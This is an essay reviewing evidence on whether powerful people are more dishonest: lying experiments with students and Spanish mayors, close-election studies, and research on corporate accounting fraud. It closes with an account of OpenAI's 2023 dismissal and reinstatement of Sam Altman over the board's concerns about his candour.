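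Dominance has a positive sign in every row. Power has a positive sign in the two studies of real jobs, but no reliable one where researchers assigned power at random. This contrast is better evidence for selection than the adjustments are, because random assignment stops people who seek power from being more likely to get it. But the contrast would also appear if holding power in a real job changes people and holding it briefly in a laboratory doesn't. If selection is the explanation, people must be selected mostly on something other than dominance as this questionnaire measured it.

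### Following students for fourteen years

A better way to study selection is to measure people's characters before they have any power, then measure their power years later. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in *People with disagreeable personalities*, using former students of American universities who had filled in personality questionnaires between about 1999 and 2008. In 2018, on average about 14 years later, 457 of them reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in the hierarchy.

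Disagreeable students, meaning those who were quarrelsome, cold and deceitful, ended up with about as much power as everyone else. The standardised coefficient was .045 (95% confidence interval −.04 to .14), where 1 would mean that power rose in step with disagreeableness. Extraverts gained more power, with a coefficient of .252. A second group of 214 former students, who were also rated by 540 of their co-workers, gave almost the same results. The finding didn't depend on sex, age, the size of the organisation or how ruthless its culture was.

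The co-workers' ratings suggest why being disagreeable made no difference to people's power. People who intimidated others had more power (a correlation of .21), but so did people who were generous and helpful (.36). Those who had been disagreeable as students intimidated others more but helped them less, and the two effects cancelled out. However, the co-workers rated behavior and power at the same time, so some of the intimidation may have resulted from having power, such as the ability to fire people.

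This result and Kim and Guinote's may both be right, though they seem to disagree about whether the wrong sort of people rise, because dominance and disagreeableness are different traits. Kim and Guinote class dominance as part of extraversion, the trait that did predict power, and a forceful person can be kind. Assertive people may therefore rise, while nasty ones rise no faster than anyone else. We can't learn much about liars from either result. Disagreeableness includes deceit along with coldness and bad temper, so a charming liar might score quite low on it. Anderson and colleagues did look at the separate components and found no link to power there either, but they relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

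Anderson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive's bad behavior may be a product of the position, but their own data give this little support. When they measured personality again in 2018, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If years in charge had made people noticeably more selfish and deceitful, the powerful should by then have scored higher than their former classmates. They didn't, so either they hadn't changed much or they hadn't noticed the change.

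The null result is not entirely reassuring, because if disagreeable people rise exactly as fast as agreeable ones, organisations aren't filtering them out. Disagreeable people then make up about the same share of a firm's leaders as of the population it hires from.

Most participants came from selective universities, and about two-thirds of those contacted for the first group didn't reply. The participants were all building careers in organisations, where colleagues see each other every day, whereas voters hardly ever meet the people they elect. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, although he expected that disagreeable politicians would also struggle to keep the allies they need.

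### Who wants public office

In most democracies, parties choose candidates from the people who put themselves forward, and voters choose among those candidates. Dishonest people could therefore be common in office even if voters always picked the most honest candidate on the ballot. Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2017), in *Who Runs?*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. Participants competed for a party's nomination, and the nominees then made non-binding promises to voters. Dishonest participants were more likely to enter the race, which makes sense because office is worth more to someone prepared to break the promises that won it. When voters could see what had happened at the nomination stage, dishonest participants were no longer overrepresented among the candidates.

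Outside the laboratory, the answer seems to depend on the country. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2013) gave a die-roll task to university students in India and found that those who reported implausibly high totals were more likely to want government jobs. They also gave the task to government nurses, and those who reported high totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This suggests that lying about dice has some connection with dishonesty on the job.

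Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon and colleagues (2015) used a similar task in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service in Denmark*, but found that Danish students who cheated were *less* likely to want public jobs. These students cared more about money, and the private sector pays more in Denmark.

The two results fit together if dishonest people choose jobs where they can profit from dishonesty. An Indian official may have chances to take bribes or to draw a salary without turning up, while a Danish official has few such chances and a modest salary. On this explanation, liars have no general tendency to seek public office. Selection and opportunity are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because the opportunities to cheat in a job affect who applies. Removing those opportunities would stop some officials from cheating and discourage some dishonest people from applying.

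These students were choosing careers, and most government jobs carry little power over anyone. The category includes clerks who issue fishing licences as well as ministers. The main strength of the evidence is that the students had not yet held office, so office can't have made them cheat.

People can also start lying while campaigning for office. Kanthak (2016) describes laboratory elections in which candidates told voters how qualified they were and could exaggerate. They exaggerated more when winning was worth more, but even when they had every reason to want the best candidate to win, only about half told the truth. The proposed explanation is that candidates expected their rivals to lie. Being honest might then let a worse candidate win, so they exaggerated too. If real campaigns work like this, a politician who was honest before running may have learned to mislead voters before holding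 any power.

### The mayors and the coin

Janezic and Gallego asked 816 Spanish mayors at the start of a survey how interested they were in a detailed report of the results. At the end, each mayor tossed a coin and would receive the report only if the coin came up heads.

About 68% of the mayors reported heads. By the coin-flip formula, roughly 36% of those who got tails must have lied. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 42%, so chance alone didn't produce the result. The rate was probably higher among mayors who wanted the report, because the others had no reason to lie.

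The mayors' study had no group of non-mayors doing the same thing, so it can't show whether mayors lie more than their neighbors do. Among the Americans who tossed a coin for a raffle, about 27% of the losers lied, but they can't serve as the comparison group because they differed from the mayors in country, prize and nearly everything else. Someone who would never cheat for money might see no harm in fibbing to get a free report, especially one about a survey he has just spent time filling in.

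Even if the study had included the mayors' neighbors and only 20% of them had lied, this wouldn't show that holding office had made the mayors less honest. The mayors might have been readier to lie when they first stood for election, or might have picked up the habit while campaigning. The coin toss does rule out greater opportunity as an explanation, because a mayor's toss is no more private than anyone else's. To find out whether dishonest people seek office or office changes them, researchers would need to test the same people before and after they took office, or compare mayors with candidates who narrowly lost.

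Among the Spanish mayors, men and women lied about equally often. Members of the country's two main parties lied more than other mayors, which could mean that big parties attract liars, promote them or train them.

The finding that drew most attention was that mayors who reported heads were more likely to win re-election, by about 8 percentage points. Janezic and Gallego suggest that dishonesty might help politicians survive in office. If so, the advantage for mayors willing to lie would be larger than 8 points, because most mayors who reported heads really did get heads. Out of 100 mayors, about 50 got heads and another 18 lied. If 36% of the 50 who got heads would also have lied if they had got tails, that adds another 18, so about 36 of the 68 who reported heads were willing to lie, compared with none of those who reported tails. The advantage for those willing to lie would then have been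 around 15 points, which is very large.

Reanalysis of the same data has since cast doubt on this. The original comparison counted mayors who retired as not re-elected. Among the 627 mayors who stood again, the gap is 6 points with a standard error of 4, which is not significant. Janezic and Gallego had reported that the relationship held in this smaller group, but their calculation included a term that let the effect of reporting heads vary with how close the previous election had been. As a result, their main estimate applies only to mayors whose previous election was tied. When the term is removed, the result is no longer significant. The journal declined to publish the criticism on the grounds that it added too little to the discussion.

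The criticism is correct, but it doesn't show that lying has no effect on re-election. Six points is close to eight, and the uncertainty around the six-point estimate allows for anything from a slight disadvantage for mayors who reported heads to an advantage of about 14 points. The data can't support the claim that voters reward liars. Part of the original gap may exist because honest mayors are more willing to retire, which would also leave more liars in office over time, even if voters didn't favor them.

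### Narrow winners and narrow losers

When an election is decided by a few votes, the winner and the runner-up are often similar. Both wanted the office, won a party's nomination, and campaigned. Chance events, such as rain on polling day, may have decided which of them won. Comparing many narrow winners with many narrow losers is therefore a rough substitute for assigning real offices at random.

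Bastos (2025) applied this method to Brazilian mayors, using the wealth that politicians must declare. The average mayor gained only modestly from holding office. However, mayors earned an extra 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year compared with runners-up in towns with weak institutions, and an extra 6 to 8 points in towns without a local radio news station. Gains were smaller in towns with a local oversight council. Similar people gained more from the same office where fewer others were watching, as the opportunity explanation predicts. But declared wealth is only an indirect measure of dishonesty. A mayor can get richer legally, and one who is stealing has good reason not to declare the proceeds, so the figures may miss the worst cases.

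*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Daniel Enemark, Clark Gibson and colleagues, 2016) came closer to measuring character. Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election played games for money that measured reciprocity, the practice of repaying a good turn. Everyone played by the same rules, so the winners' official powers gave them no advantage. Those who had held office reciprocated more. Since the two groups should have been alike before the election, Enemark and his co-authors concluded that holding office had changed how the winners behaved.

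This is unusually direct evidence that office changes people in some way, and the change looks like an improvement. But reciprocity only partly overlaps with honesty. If someone trusts you on the understanding that you will pay them back, letting them down is close to breaking a promise. A councillor who takes a builder's money and then gets him the contract also reciprocates, but at the town's expense, and he then has something to hide from everyone else there. Enemark and his co-authors point out that corrupt deals need reciprocity just as vote trading and help for constituents do. Office may have taught the Zambian winners to keep their word to the people they deal with, which is part of being honest, without making them more truthful towards the public.

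The obvious next experiment would be to have narrow election winners and narrow losers toss a coin and report the result. If 36% of winners and 26% of losers lied after an unlucky toss, researchers would need about 1,500 winners and 1,500 losers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

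## Do executives and owners with more control misreport more?

Studies usually find more accounting fraud at companies where the chief executive dominates the other executives and the board. The results for controlling owners are mixed. Most of these studies compare companies where someone has a lot of control with similar companies where nobody does, because companies don't choose chief executives at random and contests for the top job are rarely close enough to compare winners with nearly identical losers. All of the studies rely on fraud that has come to light, and powerful people may be better at hiding it.

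### Frauds that nobody catches

Suppose that 100 companies have weak chief executives and 100 have powerful ones, and that regulators catch five companies in each group. The groups look equally honest. But perhaps 10 companies with weak chief executives cheated and regulators caught half of them, while 20 companies with powerful chief executives cheated and regulators caught only a quarter. The share of companies caught is

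share caught = share guilty × chance that a guilty company gets caught,

so 5% could be 10% × 50% or 20% × 25%. Researchers see the left-hand side and have to work out both numbers on the right.

The error can also go the other way if journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) watch companies with famous, domineering bosses more closely.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud was exposed in late 2001. After the scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers looking for similar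 frauds had strong reason to check them too.

Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since nobody had expected the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients, it couldn't have deterred companies from cheating. They assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies and that the scrutiny exposed every cheat among them. Under those assumptions, the normal chance of detection is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

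Their figures for restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, show how this works. Excluding clerical errors, about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, compared with about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so in normal times only about a third of these misstatements come out. The equivalent estimates were 0.29 for frauds exposed by auditors, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud, and 0.52 for enforcement cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

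Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives their estimate that about 10% of large listed companies are committing fraud in any year (7% to 14%).

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies holds up fairly well. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, there was no clear difference in how often the two groups were caught. The assumption that the scrutiny caught everyone is surely false, but correcting it would only raise the estimate of how much fraud stays hidden. A bigger worry is that nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to accounts that a calmer auditor would have accepted. Some of the extra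 restatements would then reflect stricter standards, and the share of real misstatements that stay hidden would be smaller than estimated.

The 10% estimate also combines a count of lawsuits with a detection rate for other kinds of misconduct. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47 gives about 7%. Dyck and colleagues chose the other, lower rate because auditors are less likely to uncover some of what shareholders sue over, such as a failure to disclose price-fixing. The companies settled these lawsuits out of court, so nobody proved that anyone had meant to deceive, and this estimate of alleged fraud will include some honest mistakes.

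The one-third figure is an average for all companies, so it doesn't show whether powerful chief executives hide fraud better. But when two-thirds of frauds stay hidden, even a moderate difference in concealment could distort comparisons based on caught companies. If regulators caught 40% of frauds under weak chief executives and 25% under powerful ones, the same number of caught frauds in each group would mean 1.6 times as many frauds under powerful chief executives.

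### When insiders run both management and the board

A company's board is supposed to supervise its managers, which is difficult if the managers control the board. Dunn (2004), in *The Impact of Insider Power on Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared 103 firms convicted of issuing fraudulent accounts between 1992 and 1996 with a matched sample. Fraud was more likely where insiders held the key management jobs, sat on the board, and owned part of the firm.

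A conviction is much better evidence of lying than a lawsuit that ended in a settlement, but convicted firms are a small, unusual share of the firms that cheat. Dunn's comparison understates how much more fraud powerful insiders commit if they are good at hiding it, and overstates the difference if prosecutors prefer cases with an obvious ringleader.

Jenny Chu, Patricia Dechow and two colleagues also found more earnings manipulation under powerful chief executives (Cambridge Judge Business School, *What motivates a firm to manipulate earnings?*, 2017). They studied American companies that, according to the SEC, had manipulated their earnings between 1985 and 2010. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he earned much more than the next highest-paid executive, had few independent directors on the board, or chaired the board.

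High expectations also mattered. The manipulating companies had often beaten analysts' profit forecasts for years, and investors expected them to keep doing so. This makes the result for power harder to interpret, because a board that expects spectacular results may give a star chief executive high pay and a lot of freedom. He then has more power than other chief executives, but is also under more pressure to deliver those results.

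### Colleagues who owe the boss their jobs

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured power more specifically, as the shares of top executives and of directors appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. If three of the four other top executives and five of the ten directors were appointed after the chief executive took over, the shares are 75% and 50%. Those appointees may feel they owe her their jobs and be slow to question her figures.

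Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model with separate equations for the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that it is caught. The model can distinguish the two only if it includes a factor that affects one and not the other. For example, a sudden fall in the share price often leads lawyers to search a company's old accounts, but it can't have influenced a decision to cheat two years earlier. If companies with many appointees are caught less often even after such a fall, this suggests that they are better at hiding fraud. The estimates are reliable only if these assumptions hold, since nobody sees the frauds that stay hidden.

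Khanna and coauthors found that companies whose chief executives had appointed more of their colleagues were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. They call the relationship "economically meaningful" as well as statistically significant. Chief executives with more appointees were also less likely to lose their jobs when the fraud came out.

These results fit the opportunity explanation well. Suppose a chief executive would lose $20 million if the board fired her for fraud. With a one-in-three chance of exposure and a 60% chance of dismissal if exposed, the expected cost of cheating is $4 million. If her appointees cut the chance of exposure to one in four and the chance of dismissal to 40%, the expected cost falls to $2 million. A fraud that would earn her $3 million is now profitable on average, although she has become no less honest.

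But cause and effect could run the other way. A chief executive who plans to cheat may first fill the company with friendly people. Honest directors who suspect something may also resign, leaving vacancies for her to fill. Either would produce a link between appointees and fraud even if appointees never made cheating more likely.

Khanna and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the link exists only because chief executives who plan fraud appoint more of their own people. They used deaths, which change the number of appointees whether or not a chief executive plans fraud. When a director or executive dies, the chief executive can usually appoint a successor, and when a chief executive dies, the next one starts with almost no appointees. Appointees were still linked to fraud when only deaths had changed their number, so planned fraud can't be the whole explanation. The link also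 held in a test based on how remote a company's headquarters was.

The deaths of executives and directors are the most convincing of these. But a chief executive's death changes much more than the number of appointees, since the successor is new to the job and has had little time to build up a fraud or a reputation to protect. Remoteness is the least convincing, because journalists and regulators may also find it harder to watch a company far from a big city.

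Khanna and colleagues also looked at whether chief executives knew their colleagues from earlier jobs, schools or social clubs. These ties had insignificant effects on fraud, although their pre-publication summary described some of the results as only "mostly insignificant". The contrast suggests that friendship matters less than dependence. A director who owes the chief executive his seat may be less willing to annoy her than one who went to school with her.

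Directors' own connections can also matter. Kuang and Lee (2017), in *Corporate fraud and external social connectedness of independent directors*, used a similar two-equation model on 17,688 yearly observations of American companies from 1999 to 2013. Companies whose independent directors had more contacts outside the company were no more likely to commit fraud. But when they did commit it, each increase of one standard deviation in connectedness reduced the chance of detection by 22.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a one-in-three chance of detection would fall to about 26%. Fraud at companies with better-connected directors also went on longer before anyone found it, and the authorities charged fewer people.

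Kuang and Lee think well-connected directors help keep fraud quiet because they have the most to lose from a scandal. They found that such directors had trouble getting seats on other boards after a fraud came out. If this explanation is right, the directors' influence makes them less candid about other people's cheating but doesn't lead them to cheat themselves.

### Pressure on the finance chief

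A chief executive rarely prepares the accounts. The chief financial officer does, and is supposed to make sure they are accurate. Either of them might start a fraud. In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2011) tried to work out which one usually does.

One study compared companies whose accounting manipulations came to light between 1982 and 2005 with similar companies not known to have manipulated their accounts. Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies had no more to gain from a higher share price than those at the other companies, and they faced heavy legal costs if caught. This suggests that they didn't take part for the money. The chief executives of the manipulating companies had both more to gain and more power than chief executives elsewhere.

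Feng and colleagues also found that the manipulating companies had changed finance chiefs more often in the three years before the fraud. They suggest that some finance chiefs lost their jobs for refusing to take part. They also found that the SEC, in its accounts of the cases, described the chief executive as the organiser more often than the finance chief, and more often demanded that the chief executive give back his gains.

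This evidence is not conclusive, because finance chiefs also leave when a company is doing badly, which is when the temptation to manipulate accounts is strongest. A finance chief who is caught also has good reason to tell investigators that his boss made him do it, which would affect what the SEC writes. But pressure from above would explain all three findings, unlike finance chiefs' own greed.

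Henry Friedman, an accounting professor at UCLA, developed a theory of how this pressure works, which Financial Executives International describes in *‘Powerful’ CEOs and Their CFO Scapegoats*. He uses the example of HealthSouth, a hospital company whose chief executive told the finance chief to "fix it" when the results were disappointing. Friedman argues that punishing finance chiefs more harshly can make accounts less accurate, because the finance chiefs may find better ways to avoid getting caught.

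A higher penalty for fraud could lead a finance chief to hide it better rather than refuse to take part, as an invented example shows. Suppose he thinks that refusing would cost him $800,000 on average, because he would probably lose his job. Going along carries a one-in-three chance of a $2 million penalty, an average cost of about $670,000, so he goes along even though he gains nothing from the fraud. The government then raises the penalty to $3 million, which raises the average cost of going along to $1 million, and he should now refuse. But if he can hide the fraud well enough to cut the chance of detection to one in four, the average cost falls to $750,000, so he still goes along and investors are less likely to find out.

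So powerful people can cause lies that are told by less powerful people who aren't otherwise inclined to lie. In a study of individual liars, the finance chief who signs the false accounts would count as a dishonest person with less power than his boss. In *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, Li and colleagues attributed such people's lies to their low esteem, but here the finance chief lies because his boss wants him to.

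### From optimism to fraud

Some financial misreporting begins when executives are too optimistic about the future. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, examined 49 companies that the SEC had acted against. Only about a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. They put many of the famous scandals in the intentional group, including Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco. In the other three-quarters, the first misstatement reflected optimism and wasn't necessarily deliberate, but it later forced executives to choose between admitting a shortfall and lying.

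Suppose a company makes a true profit of $100 million every quarter. Its chief executive is sure that sales are about to rise, so she counts $5 million of next quarter's profit early and reports $105 million. Sales don't rise. Next quarter she has only $95 million left to report, so she borrows $10 million from the following quarter to reach $105 million again. To keep reporting the same profit, she has to borrow $15 million in the third quarter and $20 million in the fourth. She believed her figures at the start, but by the fourth quarter she almost certainly doesn't.

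She becomes dishonest only once telling the truth would also mean admitting to all the earlier misstatements. This could happen to someone who isn't unusually greedy.

Power could make this more likely in two ways. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that powerful people will notice possible rewards more than risks, which would make their forecasts too hopeful. A finance chief who depends on the chief executive is also less likely to tell her that a forecast is unrealistic. But Schrand and Zechman's finding is about overconfidence, not power, and Chu, Dechow and their colleagues found weaker evidence for overconfidence than for power.

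The 49 companies were also all caught, so the sample probably leaves out many optimists. If the chief executive's sales had risen as she expected, the extra profit would have offset the earlier overstatement, and nobody would have known that the accounts were wrong. Good luck is less likely to hide a deliberate fraud. The share that begin with optimism may therefore be higher than three-quarters among all companies that overstate their profits, caught or not.

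### Executives who already had a record

Executives' conduct before they took office helps predict who will cheat, though it shouldn't help much if office is what makes people dishonest. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Their offences had nothing to do with accounting and included drunk driving, drug charges, domestic violence and speeding.

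In an early draft, Davidson and colleagues compared 110 companies that had committed fraud with 110 similar ones that hadn't. When the fraud began, 20% of the chief executives at the fraudulent companies (about 22 people) had a record, compared with 5% (five or six people) at the others.

If these percentages hold generally and one company in ten commits fraud, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, then 100 of every 1,000 companies are fraudulent, and 20 of those have a chief executive with a record. Another 45 chief executives with records run honest companies. That means 20 of the 65 chief executives with records (31%) run fraudulent companies, compared with 80 of the 935 without (9%). A record would therefore signal more than triple the risk of fraud, but most chief executives with one would still run honest companies, and most frauds would happen under chief executives without one.

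The draft also compared the chief executive and finance chief within each of 75 fraudulent companies. An executive with a record was more likely to be the one the SEC named as responsible. Differences between companies can't explain this, because both executives had the same board and auditors. The SEC might be quicker to blame someone with a record, but companies run by such people were also more likely to meet or barely beat analysts' forecasts, which is a common sign of milder manipulation of the figures and doesn't depend on whom the SEC pursues.

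This favors the selection explanation. If holding office had gradually corrupted these chief executives or their companies, the risk of fraud should have risen the longer they stayed, and Davidson and colleagues found no such rise. But the record only had to predate the fraud, so some of these people may have picked up their speeding tickets when they were already senior executives used to getting their way.

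The results were different for chief executives who owned luxury goods, such as a boat, a plane or a car worth more than $75,000. They were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves. But during their tenure, the risk of fraud at their companies rose, the SEC named other insiders more often, and unintentional accounting errors became more common. Their boards also monitored them less closely over time. Davidson and colleagues conclude that these chief executives let controls weaken. If so, a chief executive can make a company less honest by giving her colleagues more opportunity to cheat, even if she becomes no less honest herself.

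Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni, in *Enhancing and Transcending the Self*, also argue that the person matters as well as the position. They found that fraud was more likely under chief executives who cared most about power, wealth and success, and less likely under those who cared more about other people's welfare. Years of running a company might have made some of these executives value power more, but Pichler and colleagues think this unlikely because people's priorities among their values become fairly stable as they grow up.

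Their paper opens with Bernard Ebbers, who ran the telephone company WorldCom and went to prison for one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. He told an interviewer that he had "a 1,000 percent clear conscience". If he meant it, a questionnaire about honesty would not have identified him as dishonest.

### Owners who can't be outvoted

Shareholders can join together to remove a chief executive, unless that executive holds most of the votes. Dunn's study of convicted firms suggests that ownership makes fraud more likely when the same insiders also run the company and sit on its board, but there are also reasons to expect ownership to make fraud less likely.

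An owner who controls the votes may have less reason to misreport, because she doesn't have to worry about losing her job after one bad quarter. If she plans to keep her shares for decades, a temporary rise in the price also does little for her. Pichler and colleagues cite two studies that support this argument and count against the view that discretion makes managers less honest. Shi and colleagues found that pressure from big investors and analysts led to more fraud. Connelly and colleagues found that managers committed less financial misconduct when shareholders gave them more freedom.

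An owner with a large stake also bears much of the loss that fraud causes the company. Dyck and colleagues point out that a manager who owns only a small part of a company may break the law for his own benefit even when the company loses more than he gains. Someone who owns 60% of the shares would bear 60% of that loss.

Shares with extra votes weaken this restraint. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, so the other shareholders can't vote him out. But if a fraud costs the shareholders $100 million, he loses only $10 million.

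A secure founder may also have different things to hide. He has less need to exaggerate profits, but he might not want other shareholders to know that the company rents its offices from his brother.

Research on founding families is divided. In *Founding Family Ownership and Earnings Quality*, Dechun Wang (2006) found that among large American companies in the S&P 500, those with more family ownership had smaller abnormal accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that normal business doesn't explain. Large gaps can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. By this measure, family owners seem more honest than others, or at least under less pressure to report good results.

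Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha found nearly the opposite in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005). They compared 159 American companies that had restated their earnings with 159 that hadn't, and restatements were more likely where the chief executive belonged to the founding family. They found no relationship between restatements and the board's independence. A restatement can result from an honest error, so these findings aren't direct evidence of lying.

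The two results may both be right, because Wang measured how much families owned, while Agrawal and Chadha looked at whether a family member ran the company. A family that owns a company and hires an outsider to run it has a strong interest in accurate figures, because it relies on them to check on the manager. When a family member is in charge, the people who know the true figures and the people who could object to false ones may be relatives.

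The results are less favorable to controlling owners at companies where some shares carry extra votes. Jennifer Francis, Katherine Schipper and Linda Vincent (2005) found that reported profits were generally less informative to investors at American companies with two classes of shares. Investors may have distrusted those companies, with or without good reason. Ting Li and Nataliya Zaiats (2017) studied such companies in 19 countries and found that they managed their profits through accounting adjustments more than companies with a single class of shares did. However, founders choose whether to issue shares with extra votes, and a founder with something to hide might be keener to have them, so we can't tell whether the votes made founders less honest.

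Ronald Anderson, Augustine Duru and David Reeb (2009) found that, among the 2,000 largest American industrial companies, outsiders could learn less about those controlled by founders or their heirs. Ashiq Ali, Tai-Yuan Chen and Suresh Radhakrishnan (2007) found that family companies in the S&P 500 published better-quality profit figures than others and were more likely to warn investors of bad news, but disclosed less about how they were governed. These families seem to have been fairly truthful about their companies' performance, where they had little to gain from lying, and less candid about their own control.

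## What happened when OpenAI's board questioned its chief executive's candour?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had much less formal protection than a founder who holds most of the votes. A non-profit's board governed the company and could dismiss him. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares. In November 2023 the board dismissed him for a lack of candour, but within five days he had a deal to return. His accusers have since repeated the charge and he has denied it, both under oath, but no court has ruled on it.

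### The charge and the memos behind it

OpenAI (2023) published the board's statement on 17 November. The directors wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples and didn't accuse him of lying.

Four directors removed him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

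Sutskever had made a stronger accusation in private. He described it under oath on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. A forum user posted part of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The independent directors had asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints, and he sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He feared leaks, so he sent it in a form that would disappear. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam".

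When a lawyer asked what the lying in one episode consisted of, Sutskever said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager who appears to promise the same job to two people may have deceived at least one of them, but he may also have changed his mind between the two conversations, or been so vague that each heard what he hoped to hear. To tell which had happened, the memo's readers would have needed to know exactly what Altman said to each man and when.

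The memo also drew on fewer independent sources than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

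This weakens the memo's second-hand stories more than the screenshots, since a genuine message is evidence of what someone wrote, whoever passes it on. The board also had other information. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former employees and reported that directors had already found Altman less than forthcoming on several matters.

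### Did a safety panel approve the new features?

One allegation should be easier to check than the rest because it concerns a specific statement that should have left paperwork. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, the journalist Ronan Farrow wrote in April 2026 that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

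Toner had made a broader version of this claim in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman gave directors "inaccurate information" about OpenAI's safety processes (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). Altman disputes or doesn't recall several of the events in Farrow's reporting, and he denies being dishonest.

If the documents are as Farrow describes them, what Altman told the board was false. But the documents wouldn't prove he lied, because one of his staff might have told him the panel had approved everything. To settle that, an investigator would have to find out what he had read or heard before he spoke to the board.

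In his memo, Sutskever made a separate complaint about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed releases. Sutskever conceded under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. This badly weakens his complaint but doesn't affect Toner's, which rests on documents she asked for herself.

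### Five days in November

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chairman in the same announcement and quit in protest. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Fortune (2023) reported that on the Monday after the dismissal, 700 employees threatened to leave. Murati's screenshots had filled the memo, and the board had made her interim chief executive, but even she moved to rehire Altman.

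Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. At a meeting with the board, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

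He also said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, but this wasn't a retraction. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told a jury he had switched sides to try to save the company. He confirmed in the same testimony that he had written the memo.

Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The new board's other two members were Bret Taylor, its chair, and Larry Summers. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and thanked Toner and McCauley for their efforts. He also wrote that the leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. Little more than a week earlier, executives had told the board that the company couldn't survive his absence.

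### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers formed a committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and that he would rejoin it, and published a few paragraphs summarizing the review.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

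The summary contains no finding on whether Altman told the truth, although OpenAI has treated the matter as closed. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons, which means the directors did think he hadn't been candid but leaves open whether they were right. Conduct that doesn't *mandate* removal could range from a misunderstanding to several lies that a board might forgive. The finding about product safety doesn't settle the question either, because a director can have no worries about a model and still object to being misinformed about it.

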